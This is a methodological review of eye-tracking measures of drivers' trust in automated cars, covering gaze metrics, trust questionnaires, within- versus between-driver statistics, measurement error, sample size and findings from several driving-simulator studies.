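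| Share of gaze on the automation display | total duration of glances at the display / T × 100% |
| Mean fixation duration | total duration of fixations in an area / number of fixations there |
| Time to first fixation | start of the first fixation on an area − start of the event |
| Longest off-road glance per minute | maximum duration of the off-road glances in each minute |
| Distribution of single off-road glances | F(t) = number of off-road glances lasting t or less / number of off-road glances |
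| Stationary gaze entropy | H<sub>s</sub> = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> log₂ p<sub>i</sub> |
| Gaze transition entropy | H<sub>t</sub> = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>ij</sub> log₂ p<sub>ij</sub> |

In the last two rows, p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the gaze is in area i, and p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that a gaze leaving area i moves to area j.

Most studies of trust use monitoring frequency, monitoring ratio or a similar measure. *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, a 2016 simulator study of 35 people by Hergeth and colleagues, used monitoring frequency, while Ebinger and colleagues used monitoring ratio. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose two drivers each watch the road for 12 seconds of a minute, one in twelve one-second glances and the other in three four-second glances. Both have a monitoring ratio of 20 per cent, but the first has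 a monitoring frequency of 12 and the second 3.

If the glances are evenly spaced, the first driver never looks away for more than four seconds, while the second looks away for 16 seconds at a time. The first driver is therefore certain to look up during the ten-second drift at the end of the 30-minute drive, but the second has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. The ratio does not show this difference because it equals the frequency of glances multiplied by their average length. A driver who starts to look up half as often but for twice as long keeps the same ratio.

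Monitoring frequency ignores how long each look lasts, so it doesn't work for the wariest drivers. A driver who distrusts the car enough to stare at the road for a whole minute makes only one glance in that time. As a driver becomes more worried, the frequency may therefore rise and then fall. The ratio doesn't have this problem, so researchers should calculate both.

Frequency is also imprecise when drivers seldom look up. In the 30-minute design, researchers analyse eight minutes of gaze after the swerves have begun. A driver who looks up about once a minute will make about eight checking glances in that time, and if the glances come at random, the count will typically vary by about three. Counting fixations instead of glances gives larger numbers, but only because one check of the road can contain several fixations.

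### Looking at the automation's display

The share of gaze on the automation display seems to reflect trust better than looks at the road do, because drivers have fewer other reasons to look at the display. Nkusi and colleagues measured this share for an instrument display that showed the car's speed, the speed limit and whether the automation was on. It was higher among drivers who received several takeover requests per drive than among those who received none.

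The first group also reported less trust, which fits the expected relation. But the requests to take over appeared as text on the same display, so these drivers had more to read. The measure also doesn't show why drivers looked at the display. Someone checking whether the car is keeping to the speed limit gets the same score as someone checking whether the automation is still on. Drivers may also read the display faster as they learn its layout, which would lower the share even if their trust hasn't changed.

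Mean fixation duration raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose Paul's gaze rests on the status display for 800 milliseconds. He may doubt that the car has detected the lorry ahead and be waiting for its symbol to appear. He may be interested in how the car represents the traffic. Or the symbols may be small, pale or hidden by reflected sunlight, so he needs longer to read them. ISO notes that fixation time may depend on the task and on how much useful information the display contains, and neither has to involve trust. Pupil size won't show which explanation is right, because *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* points out that pupils widen with mental workload.

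A researcher can narrow down the explanations by having each driver read the display in the parked car before the drive, to measure how long they need when nothing is at stake. If enlarging the symbols shortens the fixations, difficulty in reading was at least part of the cause. If Paul is doubtful, he should often look next at the lorry itself or move his hands to the wheel, whereas if he is interested, he could keep looking from one part of the display to another. None of these signs is conclusive, so it helps to replay a few such moments to him afterwards and ask what he was looking for.

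The average fixation duration also depends on the minimum duration that counts as a fixation. Four fixations of 110, 110, 300 and 480 milliseconds have a mean of 250 milliseconds, but a minimum of 120 milliseconds excludes the first two and raises the mean to 390. Two studies with different minimums may therefore report different averages for identical behaviour.

Time to first fixation needs an event with a clear start, such as a warning symbol lighting up or a car cutting in. It shows how soon the driver looked, but not whether they understood what they saw. A bright symbol will also attract the eyes of a driver who trusts the system. The clocks of the tracker and the simulator must also agree, or every measured time will be wrong by the same amount.

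Some drivers never look, and leaving them out makes the group seem quicker to look than it was. Suppose five drivers have ten seconds to notice a symbol. Three of them look at it, after one, two and three seconds, and the other two never do. The average for those who looked is two seconds, but the median for all five is three. Researchers should report how many drivers never looked and use survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for events that some people don't experience during the study. Drivers who were already looking when the event began need separate treatment, because they may have been looking there by chance.

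### Long looks away

Drivers who trust the car may look away from the road for longer. In *How Long Does It Take to Relax?*, Omozik, Yang and colleagues used video of people using what seemed to be a Level 3 car to measure each driver's longest off-road glance in each minute. After 11 minutes, the median was four seconds, but individual drivers' longest glances ranged from one second to 52.

This measure uses only the longest glance in each minute, so one tracking error or one gripping scene in a film can decide the minute's score. If Ines looks away for 40 seconds, starting 20 seconds before the end of a minute, an analyst who cuts the glance at the boundary will record a 20-second glance in each minute. It is better to assign the whole glance to the minute in which it began. Omozik and colleagues warn that shorter looks away may show interest in how the system behaves rather than a lack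 of trust.

The cumulative distribution of the durations of single off-road glances includes every glance. For each duration t in seconds, F(t) is the proportion of glances that lasted no longer than t. If half of a driver's off-road glances last up to one second and nine-tenths last up to three, then F(1) is 0.5 and F(3) is 0.9. A curve that climbs more slowly indicates a larger proportion of long glances.

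In the first experiment by Nkusi and colleagues, drivers had their eyes off the road for around 20 per cent of the time in all five drives. But the curves became flatter between the first drive and the fourth, which suggests that longer looks away became more common. An analyst with only the percentage would have missed this change. Nkusi and colleagues did not test it statistically, so it may have been chance. Their car also warned drivers who looked away from the centre of the road for more than five seconds, which discouraged the long glances that might have shown the most trust.

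The distribution doesn't show how many glances there were, so a driver who looks away three times an hour can have the same curve as one who looks away 300 times. Pooling a group's glances also gives the most weight to the people who look away most often. Researchers can avoid this weighting by calculating a curve for each driver and then averaging the curves.

### How scattered and how predictable

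Each measure so far concerns one area or one kind of look. Gaze entropy uses a formula from information theory to describe how the gaze spreads over several areas. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024) recommend it in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* because the share of time spent on each area doesn't show how the gaze moves between them.

Stationary gaze entropy measures how widely a driver's gaze is spread across areas. Suppose the probability that a driver is looking at the film is 0.7, at the road 0.2 and at the status display 0.1. For each area, the analyst multiplies the probability by its logarithm to base 2 and changes the sign. This gives 0.36 for the film, 0.46 for the road and 0.33 for the display, which add up to 1.16 bits. The maximum for three areas is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which a driver reaches by dividing their gaze equally among them. A driver who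 looks only at the film has an entropy of zero.

The result would also be 1.16 bits if the driver spent 0.7 of the time looking at the road and 0.2 at the film. Stationary entropy doesn't record which area gets the most attention, so it can't by itself distinguish a driver who ignores the road from one who rarely looks away from it. It also depends on how the analyst draws the areas. Splitting the road into left and right halves, with 0.1 each, raises the entropy in the first example from 1.16 to 1.36 bits, although the driver's gaze is unchanged. Expressing entropy as a percentage of its maximum doesn't remove the problem, because the same split lowers that percentage from 73 to 68.

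Gaze transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict where a person will look next from where they are looking now. Two drivers might both divide their gaze equally between the film, the road and the display, so that each has a stationary entropy of 1.58 bits. The first always looks from the film to the road, then to the display and back to the film, so every move is certain and the transition entropy is zero. The second is equally likely to look at either of the other two areas each time, which gives a transition entropy of one bit.

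This measure does not show why a pattern is predictable. A careful driver with a fixed routine for checking the car and a bored one who only glances between the film and the display can both score low. Workload also affects both entropies. Analysts must report whether they count successive fixations within the same area as moves. If they do, a long spell of watching the film adds many film-to-film moves and makes the gaze seem more predictable.

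Short recordings tend to underestimate transition entropy. With three areas, there are six possible moves from one area to another, and a driver who looks up from the film three times a minute may make only six moves in that minute. If a recording contains only one move away from the display, that move will look perfectly predictable. The error is largest for drivers who seldom look around, who may be the most trusting. Researchers should compare recordings with similar numbers of moves, or combine several minutes of data before calculating entropy.

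### Seeing without looking, and looking without seeing

As Ahlström and colleagues stress, drivers also take in information from the edge of their vision, and they don't process everything they look directly at. Both problems affect all nine measures.

Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020), in *Measuring Driver Perception*, examined both problems on real roads. Thirteen drivers made 91 left turns at complex city junctions. One minute after leaving each junction, they tried to pick out the road users they had met from pictures that also showed others. The drivers had looked within two degrees of 72.8 per cent of the road users who mattered for the turn, but they recognised only 36.1 per cent of them. They also recognised 18 per cent of the road users who had been more than ten degrees from where they were looking.

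Gaze did not predict which road users a driver would recognise. This may be partly because of weaknesses in the test, which Stapel and colleagues acknowledge. A driver can see a cyclist, give way and forget them a minute later, and some correct answers may have been guesses. The results are therefore a poor estimate of how much drivers miss, but they do show that drivers may not remember what they fixated on.

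According to *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand*, early eye-tracking studies of traffic inferred the role of peripheral vision from what drivers did not fixate. As the equipment improved, researchers more often counted only what drivers looked at directly. The review *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* recommends that researchers again consider where people do not look, because people may have information about a place without looking directly at it.

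There is no simple way to correct for what drivers see outside their point of gaze. Counting everything within a certain angle of the gaze as seen would require a limit that holds for driving. *Beyond the tracked line of sight* (Bickerdt, Wendland and colleagues, 2021) points out that most published limits come from laboratory tests with isolated objects on a single screen. It argues that these limits don't apply to a driver who moves their eyes freely over a wide and busy view.

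Peripheral vision matters most for measuring trust when a study compares different displays or cars. If a manufacturer replaces a small status symbol with a bright strip of light along the dashboard, drivers can notice from the corner of their eye that the automation is on. They will then look at the display less often, even if they trust the car no more than before. The same may happen within a study if some drivers have learned to follow the lane markings without looking up.

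Before the main study, researchers can test how much drivers can notice in this way by asking a few people to keep their eyes on the film and speak up as soon as the car starts to drift. If most of them notice at once, drivers in that simulator can monitor the lane without glancing at the road, and the tablet needs to go lower or further to the side.

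## Comparing gaze with trust ratings, within and between people

Researchers usually test whether these measures reflect trust by comparing them with self-reported trust, which drivers give on a questionnaire or in a single rating. The result depends on which questions researchers ask, when they ask them, and whether they compare different drivers or follow the same driver over time. For example, a driver may look at the road less as his trust grows but still look at it more than another driver who trusts the car less.

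### Choosing a trust rating

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, so many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12.

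In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this practice with 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, with one system working well and the other failing. The failing car, for example, seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. A statistical model with a single trust dimension fitted the answers poorly. A model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted better, though not by every usual criterion. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, and Scharowski and colleagues recommend keeping them separate.

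The second dimension may come from the wording of the statements. *Trust in automated vehicles* points out that people tend to answer positively and negatively phrased statements differently, which can make one attitude look like two. Whether or not the second dimension is real, looks at the road could correlate more strongly with one score than with the other. Researchers who calculate both scores should say in advance which one the main analysis will use, because testing both gives them two chances to find a correlation by luck.

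Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the Jian scale is skewed towards positive ratings. If many drivers score near the top, the correlation with gaze weakens because the scale can't separate those who trust the car from those who trust it a great deal. The correlation would stay the same if every driver scored one point too high. Many researchers also reword the scale's statements to suit their system. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes easily undermine a validated scale.

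Körber's 2019 questionnaire is broader, with 19 statements. Some are directly about trust ("I trust the system"), while others concern how predictable the system is, how easy it is to understand, what its developers intend, how readily the person trusts automation in general, and whether they have used something similar. Averaging all 19 would make a driver seem more trusting merely for having driven a similar car. When comparing trust with gaze, it is better to use the direct statements for the main analysis and the others to interpret the results. For instance, a driver who finds the system hard to understand may look at its display often without distrusting it.

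Both questionnaires have drawn criticism in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for research on human-robot interaction. Its expert review *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) gives Körber's questionnaire 62 per cent for the quality of its development, and notes that two items were added late and not covered by the statistical analysis. The database's entry on the Jian scale objects that its developers tested single words and did not report how they turned them into statements.

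Both questionnaires are too long to repeat every few minutes, so researchers often ask for a single rating to follow trust during a drive. *Trust in automated vehicles* advises doing this only when there is no alternative. One reason is that a single rating is less reliable. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance, was 0.94 for the 12-item Jian scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). If all the scale's items are equally good, the standard formula relating reliability to scale length gives about 0.57 for one item and 0.80 for three.

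*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-item version of the scale for repeated use, which seems a good compromise for a drive with only a few pauses. However, its participants had read about systems that performed either well or badly, so their trust varied widely, which raises reliability. Drivers who have all experienced the same car will differ less in their trust, so the questions will probably be less reliable for them.

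Researchers should also check that no questionnaire item is about where drivers look. The nine-item scale that Manchon and colleagues used to select their drivers includes the statement "Rather than monitoring the driving environment, I could focus on other activities confidently." Drivers who agree with it are partly predicting their own gaze, so a relation between the scale and gaze is less surprising. Such an analysis is worth repeating without that item.

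### When to ask, and what asking changes

A trust rating before the first drive records what people expect of the car. They need a description of it first, or one driver may imagine a robotaxi and another a car with lane-keeping assistance. A second rating after a practice drive shows how much experience with the car has changed that expectation. Researchers can often identify in advance the points where trust is likely to change, and further ratings belong there.

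Trust ratings taken only before and after a drive can miss how trust changes during it. In Manchon and colleagues' study, a simulated car braked hard twice, once for roadworks and once behind a slow truck, and most drivers found the truck event more critical. Among drivers who met the roadworks first, trust rose after that event and fell back after the truck. Among those who met the truck first, trust stayed about level at first and grew later. The first and last ratings alone would have shown that trust rose, but not these different patterns.

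The timing of the ratings also has to match the gaze data. If Paul rates his trust seconds after the car brakes hard, his answer will largely reflect the braking, and it makes little sense to compare it with his average gaze over the previous ten minutes. Researchers should ask how much he trusts the car at that moment and compare his answer with his gaze over a short period just before it.

Asking drivers to rate their trust can also change how they behave. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* warns that answering 12 items interrupts people and may influence how they deal with the system. If each item takes five seconds, the full scale takes a minute, and asking it eight times would take up more than half of a 15-minute drive. A single spoken question takes a few seconds, but even that can make drivers look at the road. They may also remember their last answer and repeat it to seem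 consistent.

Researchers can avoid some of the effect that trust questions have on gaze. They can ask the questions aloud, so that drivers don't have to look at a screen to answer, and exclude gaze data from the start of each question until, say, 30 seconds after the answer. To test whether the questions have a longer effect, they can ask a random half of the drivers every few minutes and the other half only before and after the drive. If the first half looks at the road more between questions than the other half does, the questions are probably the reason.

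### Two questions about trust and looking

Suppose Ines, Paul and a third driver, Leila, each make three drives in the same car. After each drive, they rate their trust from 1 to 7, and an eye tracker measures the share of time they looked at the road. The numbers are invented.

| Driver | Drive 1 | Drive 2 | Drive 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | trust 1, road 30% | trust 2, road 25% | trust 3, road 20% | trust 2, road 25% |
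| Leila | trust 3, road 40% | trust 4, road 35% | trust 5, road 30% | trust 4, road 35% |
| Paul | trust 5, road 50% | trust 6, road 45% | trust 7, road 40% | trust 6, road 45% |

In this table, people who trust the car more also watch the road more, and the correlation across the three people's averages is +1. Paul trusts the car most and watches the road most, perhaps because his film is dull, while Ines trusts it least but is too absorbed in her film to watch the road much.

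For each of the three drivers, the share of time looking at the road falls by five percentage points whenever trust rises by one point, so the correlation within each driver is −1. Pooling all nine pairs of numbers gives a correlation of +0.6, which measures neither the relationship within drivers nor the one between them.

The opposite mismatch, where gaze is related to trust between people but not within them, is just as possible. Cautious people may both distrust new technology and look around a lot out of habit. More trusting people would then look around less, but a cautious driver who came to trust the car might keep looking around as much as before.

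Evidence that gaze and trust ratings are related between people doesn't establish that they are related within people, or vice versa. Picking out the drivers who trust a car most requires the relation between people, while designing a car to detect that its driver is growing more trusting requires the relation within people.

### Keeping the answers apart

To separate differences between drivers from changes within each driver, the analyst splits each trust rating into two parts: the driver's average over all their ratings, and the rating's difference from that average, called a person-centred score. Ines's average is 2 and her person-centred scores are −1, 0 and +1. Paul's average is 6, but his person-centred scores are the same as hers because his trust grew by the same amount.

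Both parts then go into a mixed model, a form of regression that allows for several measurements from the same person:

M<sub>it</sub> = a + b<sub>B</sub>T̄<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>W</sub>(T<sub>it</sub> − T̄<sub>i</sub>) + u<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>it</sub>

M<sub>it</sub> is how much driver i looks at the road on occasion t, T<sub>it</sub> is the trust rating on that occasion, and T̄<sub>i</sub> is the driver's average rating. The coefficient b<sub>B</sub> describes the relation between people, and b<sub>W</sub> the relation within them. The term u<sub>i</sub> is how much more or less driver i tends to look at the road than their average rating predicts, and e<sub>it</sub> is the unexplained remainder. For the table, a is 15, b<sub>B</sub> is +5 and b<sub>W</sub> is −5. For Ines's first drive, the equation gives 15 + 5 × 2 − 5 × (−1), or 30 per cent, as in the table. If the analyst enters the ratings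 without splitting them, the model estimates a single coefficient that blends b<sub>B</sub> and b<sub>W</sub>.

With enough ratings per driver, the model can also let b<sub>W</sub> vary between drivers. This helps because an average slope of −5 could mean that every driver's gaze changes with their trust, or that half the drivers have a slope of −10 and the rest have a slope of 0. Three ratings per driver are too few to distinguish these cases.

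Person-centring doesn't account for changes over time. In the table, every driver's trust rises from drive to drive, so boredom with the road or practice with the car would explain the falling numbers equally well. Adding the drive number to the model can't separate these explanations, because it is perfectly correlated with the person-centred scores. The researcher needs a drive in which trust also falls, or falls for only some drivers, as in the 30-minute design with its gentle swerves.

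A mixed model also prevents the common error of treating repeated ratings from one driver as if they came from different people. If 20 drivers each give eight ratings, the study has 160 pairs of trust and gaze values. An analyst who counts these as 160 people will find a correlation of −0.16 statistically significant, but in a comparison between 20 people the correlation must reach about −0.44 to be significant.

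### How measurement error weakens the correlation

Even the right analysis will understate the relation between trust and gaze if the measurements are noisy. Suppose perfect measurements would show a correlation of −0.6 between drivers' trust and how much they look at the road. The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.86 and the gaze measure 0.6. The researcher can then expect to observe

−0.6 × √(0.86 × 0.6) = −0.43

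This weakening is called attenuation. In this example, most of it comes from the unreliability of the gaze measure, so a longer recording would help more than a longer questionnaire, which would make little difference. By the formula for the effect of length, doubling the recording time under similar conditions would raise the reliability of the gaze measure from 0.6 to 0.75. The expected correlation would then strengthen from −0.43 to −0.48.

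Researchers can estimate the reliability of a gaze measure by calculating it separately for odd and even minutes, correlating the two sets of scores, and adjusting for the fact that each covers only half the recording. This estimate will be too high as a measure of lasting differences between people, because temporary differences, such as how tired each driver is that day, affect odd and even minutes alike and raise the correlation. To find out whether the measure captures lasting differences, researchers have to record the same people on different days.

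Reversing the calculation, by dividing an observed correlation by √(0.86 × 0.6), gives an estimate of what perfect measurements would show, but it also magnifies the uncertainty. With 35 drivers, an observed correlation of −0.43 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.11 to −0.67. After the correction, the estimate is −0.6 and the interval runs from −0.16 to −0.93. The corrected figure is useful for testing a theory about trust, but judging drivers from their recordings requires the uncorrected one.

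### How many drivers a study needs

A study needs about 85 drivers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.3 between people at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and about 40 to detect one of −0.43. Many studies are smaller. The 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues had 35 drivers, which is enough to reliably detect only correlations of about −0.46 or stronger.

A small study that finds no relation is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and one that does find a relation may exaggerate it. With 35 drivers, a correlation has to reach about −0.33 to be significant. If the correlation in the whole population is −0.3, roughly four in ten such studies will reach significance, and every one of those will overstate it. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will see a stronger relation than exists. The correlations that Hergeth and colleagues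 and Walker and colleagues reported may be exaggerated for this reason.

Splitting drivers at the median into a high-trust and a low-trust half discards the differences within each half. If trust scores follow a normal distribution, the split shrinks a correlation of −0.43 to about −0.34, and the study would then need about 64 drivers instead of 40. It is better to analyse the scores themselves unless there is a practical reason to form groups.

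### From a correlation to a judgement about one driver

Suppose a car maker wants to use gaze to sort drivers into those whose trust is above the median and those whose trust is below it. The simplest rule is to assume that anyone who looks at the road less than the median driver trusts the car more than the median driver. Guessing at random would be right half the time. If trust and gaze together follow a normal distribution with correlation r, the rule is right with a probability of

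1/2 + arcsin(|r|)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. A correlation of −0.5, which many psychologists would call strong, gives 67 per cent. A correlation of −0.3 gives 60 per cent, so the rule would misjudge 40 drivers in every 100. Even −0.8 would leave one driver in five on the wrong side.

The rule does better for drivers with unusual gaze. With a correlation of −0.5, a driver who looks at the road two standard deviations less than average has an 88 per cent chance of trusting the car more than the median driver does. But few drivers are that extreme, and for someone close to the average, gaze is almost no help in predicting trust. Real gaze measures can also depart from a normal distribution. For instance, the share of time spent looking at the road can't fall below zero, and many drivers absorbed in a film may be close to zero.

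Identifying which drivers trust the car too much would be even harder, because neither the median nor the correlation shows how much trust in the car is justified.

### What studies show about differences between drivers

In Manchon and colleagues' study of 40 drivers, the distrustful group watched the road for longer, as expected. The groups did not differ detectably in how many times they glanced at the driving environment, which included the mirrors and displays, but they did differ in how long they looked at it. The researchers would have missed this difference if they had only counted glances.

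The difference in time was also modest. Group membership accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation between drivers, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.34 in size, and selecting extreme groups probably inflated that estimate.

Over the half-hour, self-reported trust rose in both groups and the number of glances at the driving environment fell by 28 per cent. This fits the idea that people look less as their trust grows. However, the analysis compared group averages, so it doesn't show whether the drivers whose trust rose most also cut their looking most. Manchon and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may simply have got used to the simulator.

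On the nine-item questionnaire, which runs from 1 to 6, trust rose by 0.77 points in the distrustful group and by 0.08 in the trustful group. Manchon and colleagues interpret this as a larger gain among people who began with low trust. Part of the difference may be regression to the mean. People with extreme scores on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next, because chance helped make the first score extreme. If everyone's trust rose by about 0.43 points and regression moved each group 0.35 points towards the middle, the result would be almost the same.

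The single rating showed no significant difference between the groups' gains. Manchon and colleagues suggest that it may be less sensitive than the nine items. The single rating may also have been less affected by regression to the mean, because they had not selected people on that item alone. Selecting drivers with one questionnaire and measuring their starting trust with a fresh one some days later would remove most of the doubt about regression.

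People also differ in driving experience. In *Trust and Visual Focus in Automated Vehicles*, Singh, Ziat and colleagues (2025) compared a total of 20 beginner and experienced drivers during a 17-minute simulated session with manual driving, uneventful automated driving and automated driving with critical events. Trust rose in both groups. Gaze changed between the conditions, particularly in response to the critical events. Singh had expected beginners to trust the automation more. In *Behind the autonomous wheel*, the thesis on this experiment, Singh (2024) reports that the groups also differed in where they directed their attention.

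In the critical condition, the beginners' lane position varied more, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the beginners relied too much on the automation. But beginners may just be worse at steering, which would produce the same result. Experience can also affect gaze for reasons other than trust. New drivers may not yet know where to look, so drivers with different amounts of experience could differ in gaze even if they all trust the car equally. A study that compares people should therefore record how long they have been driving and include it in the analysis.

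Personality could matter too. Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, tested 30 young men who had never used driver assistance. The men completed the Jian scale, a personality questionnaire and a scale for trust in other people, then drove a simulator in three conditions: a fully automated car, a manual car, and a Level 2 car that they had to supervise. The share of fixation time on the instruments rose from 7 per cent in the fully automated condition to 32 per cent at Level 2. The size of this increase was almost uncorrelated with drivers' initial trust (r = −0.03).

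That result is weak evidence against a link between trust and gaze. With 30 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.39 to 0.33, so the study could have missed a moderate relation. At Level 2, Tang and colleagues told drivers to monitor the system and showed its status on a tablet beside the instruments. In the fully automated condition, the status appeared on the windscreen. The instructions and the position of the display may have affected where drivers looked so strongly that trust made little difference. All the drivers also completed the conditions in the same order.

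The personality results are harder to interpret. Extraverted drivers increased their looking at the instruments less (−0.40), but the correlation was not significant when Tang and colleagues calculated it from ranks. Men who trusted other people more reported less initial trust in the automation, yet their braking slowed more between manual driving and Level 2. Tang and colleagues call this "social complacency" and suggest that such drivers treat the automation as a teammate. But their table compares 66 pairs of measures, and about three of these would reach significance by chance even if none were related. The idea needs to be tested in a new sample that includes women and older drivers.

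### What a personal baseline can mend

People differ so much for reasons other than trust that it seems natural to compare each driver with themselves. The researcher records how much a driver looks at the road during a quiet early period, then measures later changes from that level. This removes the effect of anything that stays constant during the drive, such as the driver's scanning habits, experience, and any constant eye-tracking error. Comparing each trust rating with the driver's first rating likewise removes differences in how people use the scale, since one driver's 5 may mean the same as another's 6.

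The baseline has to come from a similar situation, such as uneventful automated driving in the same traffic after a practice drive. Manual driving is unsuitable because steering determines where people look. In Tang and colleagues' manual condition, drivers spent less than 1 per cent of their fixation time on the instruments, so almost any supervision would have looked like a large increase.

The researcher must also decide in advance whether to express the change in percentage points or as a proportion of the starting value. If the time Ines spends looking at the road falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, and Paul's falls from 40 to 30, Paul's has fallen by more percentage points, but Ines's has halved. Ines also can't look at the road much less than she already does, so a further rise in her trust may not show in her gaze.

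Subtracting a noisy baseline adds its noise to the result. If the early and late gaze measures each have a reliability of 0.6, correlate at 0.4, and vary equally between drivers, the difference between them has a reliability of only about 0.33. When comparing randomly assigned groups, it is usually better to include the baseline as a predictor than to subtract it, because the model then weights the baseline by how well it predicts the later measure. A longer baseline period also helps by reducing the noise in the baseline.

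A baseline can't remove the effects of things that change during the drive, such as heavier traffic or a film that gets more interesting after ten minutes. It also hides any trust the driver already had when the baseline began. If Ines trusted the car completely from the first minute, her gaze may never move from its starting level, and her record would look the same as that of a driver whose distrust never changed.

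## What driving-simulator studies have found

In driving simulators, people who report more trust in an automated car usually look at the road less. The relation is often moderate, and a study of 30 or 40 drivers can easily miss it. Of the 22 articles Lee and Gutzwiller reviewed in 2025, about half reported a significant negative relation between trust and monitoring, and about half found none. A new study will probably find a negative relation, but it may not reach significance.

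### Comparing trustful and distrustful drivers

Later researchers often compare their results with *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, which Hergeth and colleagues published in 2016. While a simulated car drove itself, the study's 35 participants did a version of the surrogate reference task, a visually demanding side task in which people search a screen full of similar shapes for the one that differs. They have to look directly at the screen to do this, and every driver has the same task, so looking at the road slows each driver's search by a similar amount.

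Hergeth and colleagues compared gaze with dispositional, situational and learned trust, and found a consistent relation overall. Drivers who reported more trust checked the automation less often during the side task. Monitoring also became less frequent as trust increased over the session.

Agreement between the layers is weaker support than three separate studies would be, because the same 35 people supplied all the ratings, and someone who trusts machines in general will probably give high ratings each time. The change over the session is more informative because lasting differences between drivers can't explain it. However, practice with the simulator could have both raised trust and reduced looking, without one causing the other.

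In the study by Manchon and colleagues, the trustful drivers, who watched the road less, spent 62.8 per cent of their time on side activities, compared with 50 per cent for the distrustful drivers. The distrustful group had a larger share of women, which seems to have reduced the difference in gaze between the groups. In a regression that included both trust group and gender, women were less likely than men in the same trust group to be looking at the driving environment. But the regression included only about six trustful women and six distrustful men, and Manchon and colleagues consider the effect of gender unresolved.

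Zhang and colleagues got a less clear result in *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation* (2021). They split 48 drivers into high-trust and low-trust halves. For 30 minutes, the drivers watched variety shows or news on a tablet in the middle of the steering wheel while the simulated car drove itself. They also had to brake whenever a picture of a pedestrian appeared at either side of the simulator screen.

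The high-trust half spent significantly more time looking at the video. They also spent less time looking at the road ahead, but this difference was not significant over the whole drive (p = 0.12). In the first ten minutes they looked at the road about 27 per cent less than the low-trust half. Zhang and colleagues call that difference significant, although its p-value of 0.06 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

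The trust groups differed significantly in time spent looking at the video but not in time spent looking at the road, and these two results are compatible. Trust group accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in time spent on the video and about 6 per cent of the variation in time spent on the road. In a study of this size, an effect has to account for about 8 per cent to reach significance. The pedestrian task also gave all drivers a reason to look ahead other than checking the car.

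Drivers who spent more time looking at the road braked correctly for more of the pedestrians. The high-trust half of the drivers braked correctly less often than the low-trust half and reacted more slowly. Trust group accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in correct braking but much less of the variation in time spent looking at the road, so the high-trust drivers may also have been less ready to act on what they saw.

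### Changing the car's driving or its messages

Drivers who differ in trust may differ in many other ways, so some researchers have tried to change trust during the experiment. In the master's thesis *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, Wang (2018) divided participants into two groups and had the simulated car handle its driving tasks perfectly for one group and poorly for the other. Participants rated their trust after every phase of the drive. Those with the better car trusted it more, and higher trust went with less monitoring.

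Wang also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly under stress or excitement. Wang expected it to fall as trust rose, but concluded only that gaze appeared to be a reliable indicator of trust. In 2019, Walker and colleagues, including Wang, reported that the more people trusted the car, the less they watched the road, the more attention they paid to the side task and the lower their skin conductance was. Gaze and skin conductance together predicted trust better than either did alone.

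The thesis and the article probably describe the same experiment, since they share an author, a design and a set of measures. If so, they confirm the relation between trust and gaze only once. In a 2018 study, Walker and colleagues had already suggested that gaze could measure trust.

The advantage of combining the measures also needs to be tested on new drivers, because adding a second measure nearly always improves a prediction for the drivers whose data the researchers used to build it. Poor driving by the automation could also make people sweat and look up even if their trust ratings stayed the same. In that case, the combined measures might be detecting how alarming the ride was rather than trust.

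Petersen and colleagues varied the information the car gave its drivers but not how it drove. Thirty people each made three drives of about ten minutes while searching a touchscreen for the letter Q among many Os. The car kept to its lane and speed but could not steer around a stopped vehicle. Each drive included four stopped vehicles, and the driver had to take over for the two or three that were in the car's own lane.

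In one drive, the car gave no messages. In another, a voice announced each stopped vehicle. In the third, the voice also advised drivers whether to take control. Drivers earned a point for each completed search. They lost 15 points for coming within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 for a collision or an automatic emergency stop. The highest scorers won cash.

| Average | No message | Warning | Warning and advice |
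|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18.0% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Switches between road and elsewhere, per second | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Time from the stopped vehicle's appearance to taking control | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |

Petersen and colleagues found that drivers' trust and the share of time they spent looking at the road both changed when the car began to give warnings, but neither changed significantly when it added advice. They took the change in looking time as a sign of more trusting behaviour. The rate at which drivers switched their gaze between the road and elsewhere did not differ significantly between the drives (p = 0.41).

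Their averages suggest that the two measures disagree less than this implies. Each look at the road involves two switches, one towards it and one away. Drivers therefore looked at the road about 13 times a minute without messages, for roughly 0.8 seconds each time, and about 11 times a minute with the warning, for roughly 0.7 seconds. The number of looks and their average length each fell by about 18 per cent, together reducing the share of time spent looking at the road by a third. The number of looks varied too much for the study to detect a fall of that size.

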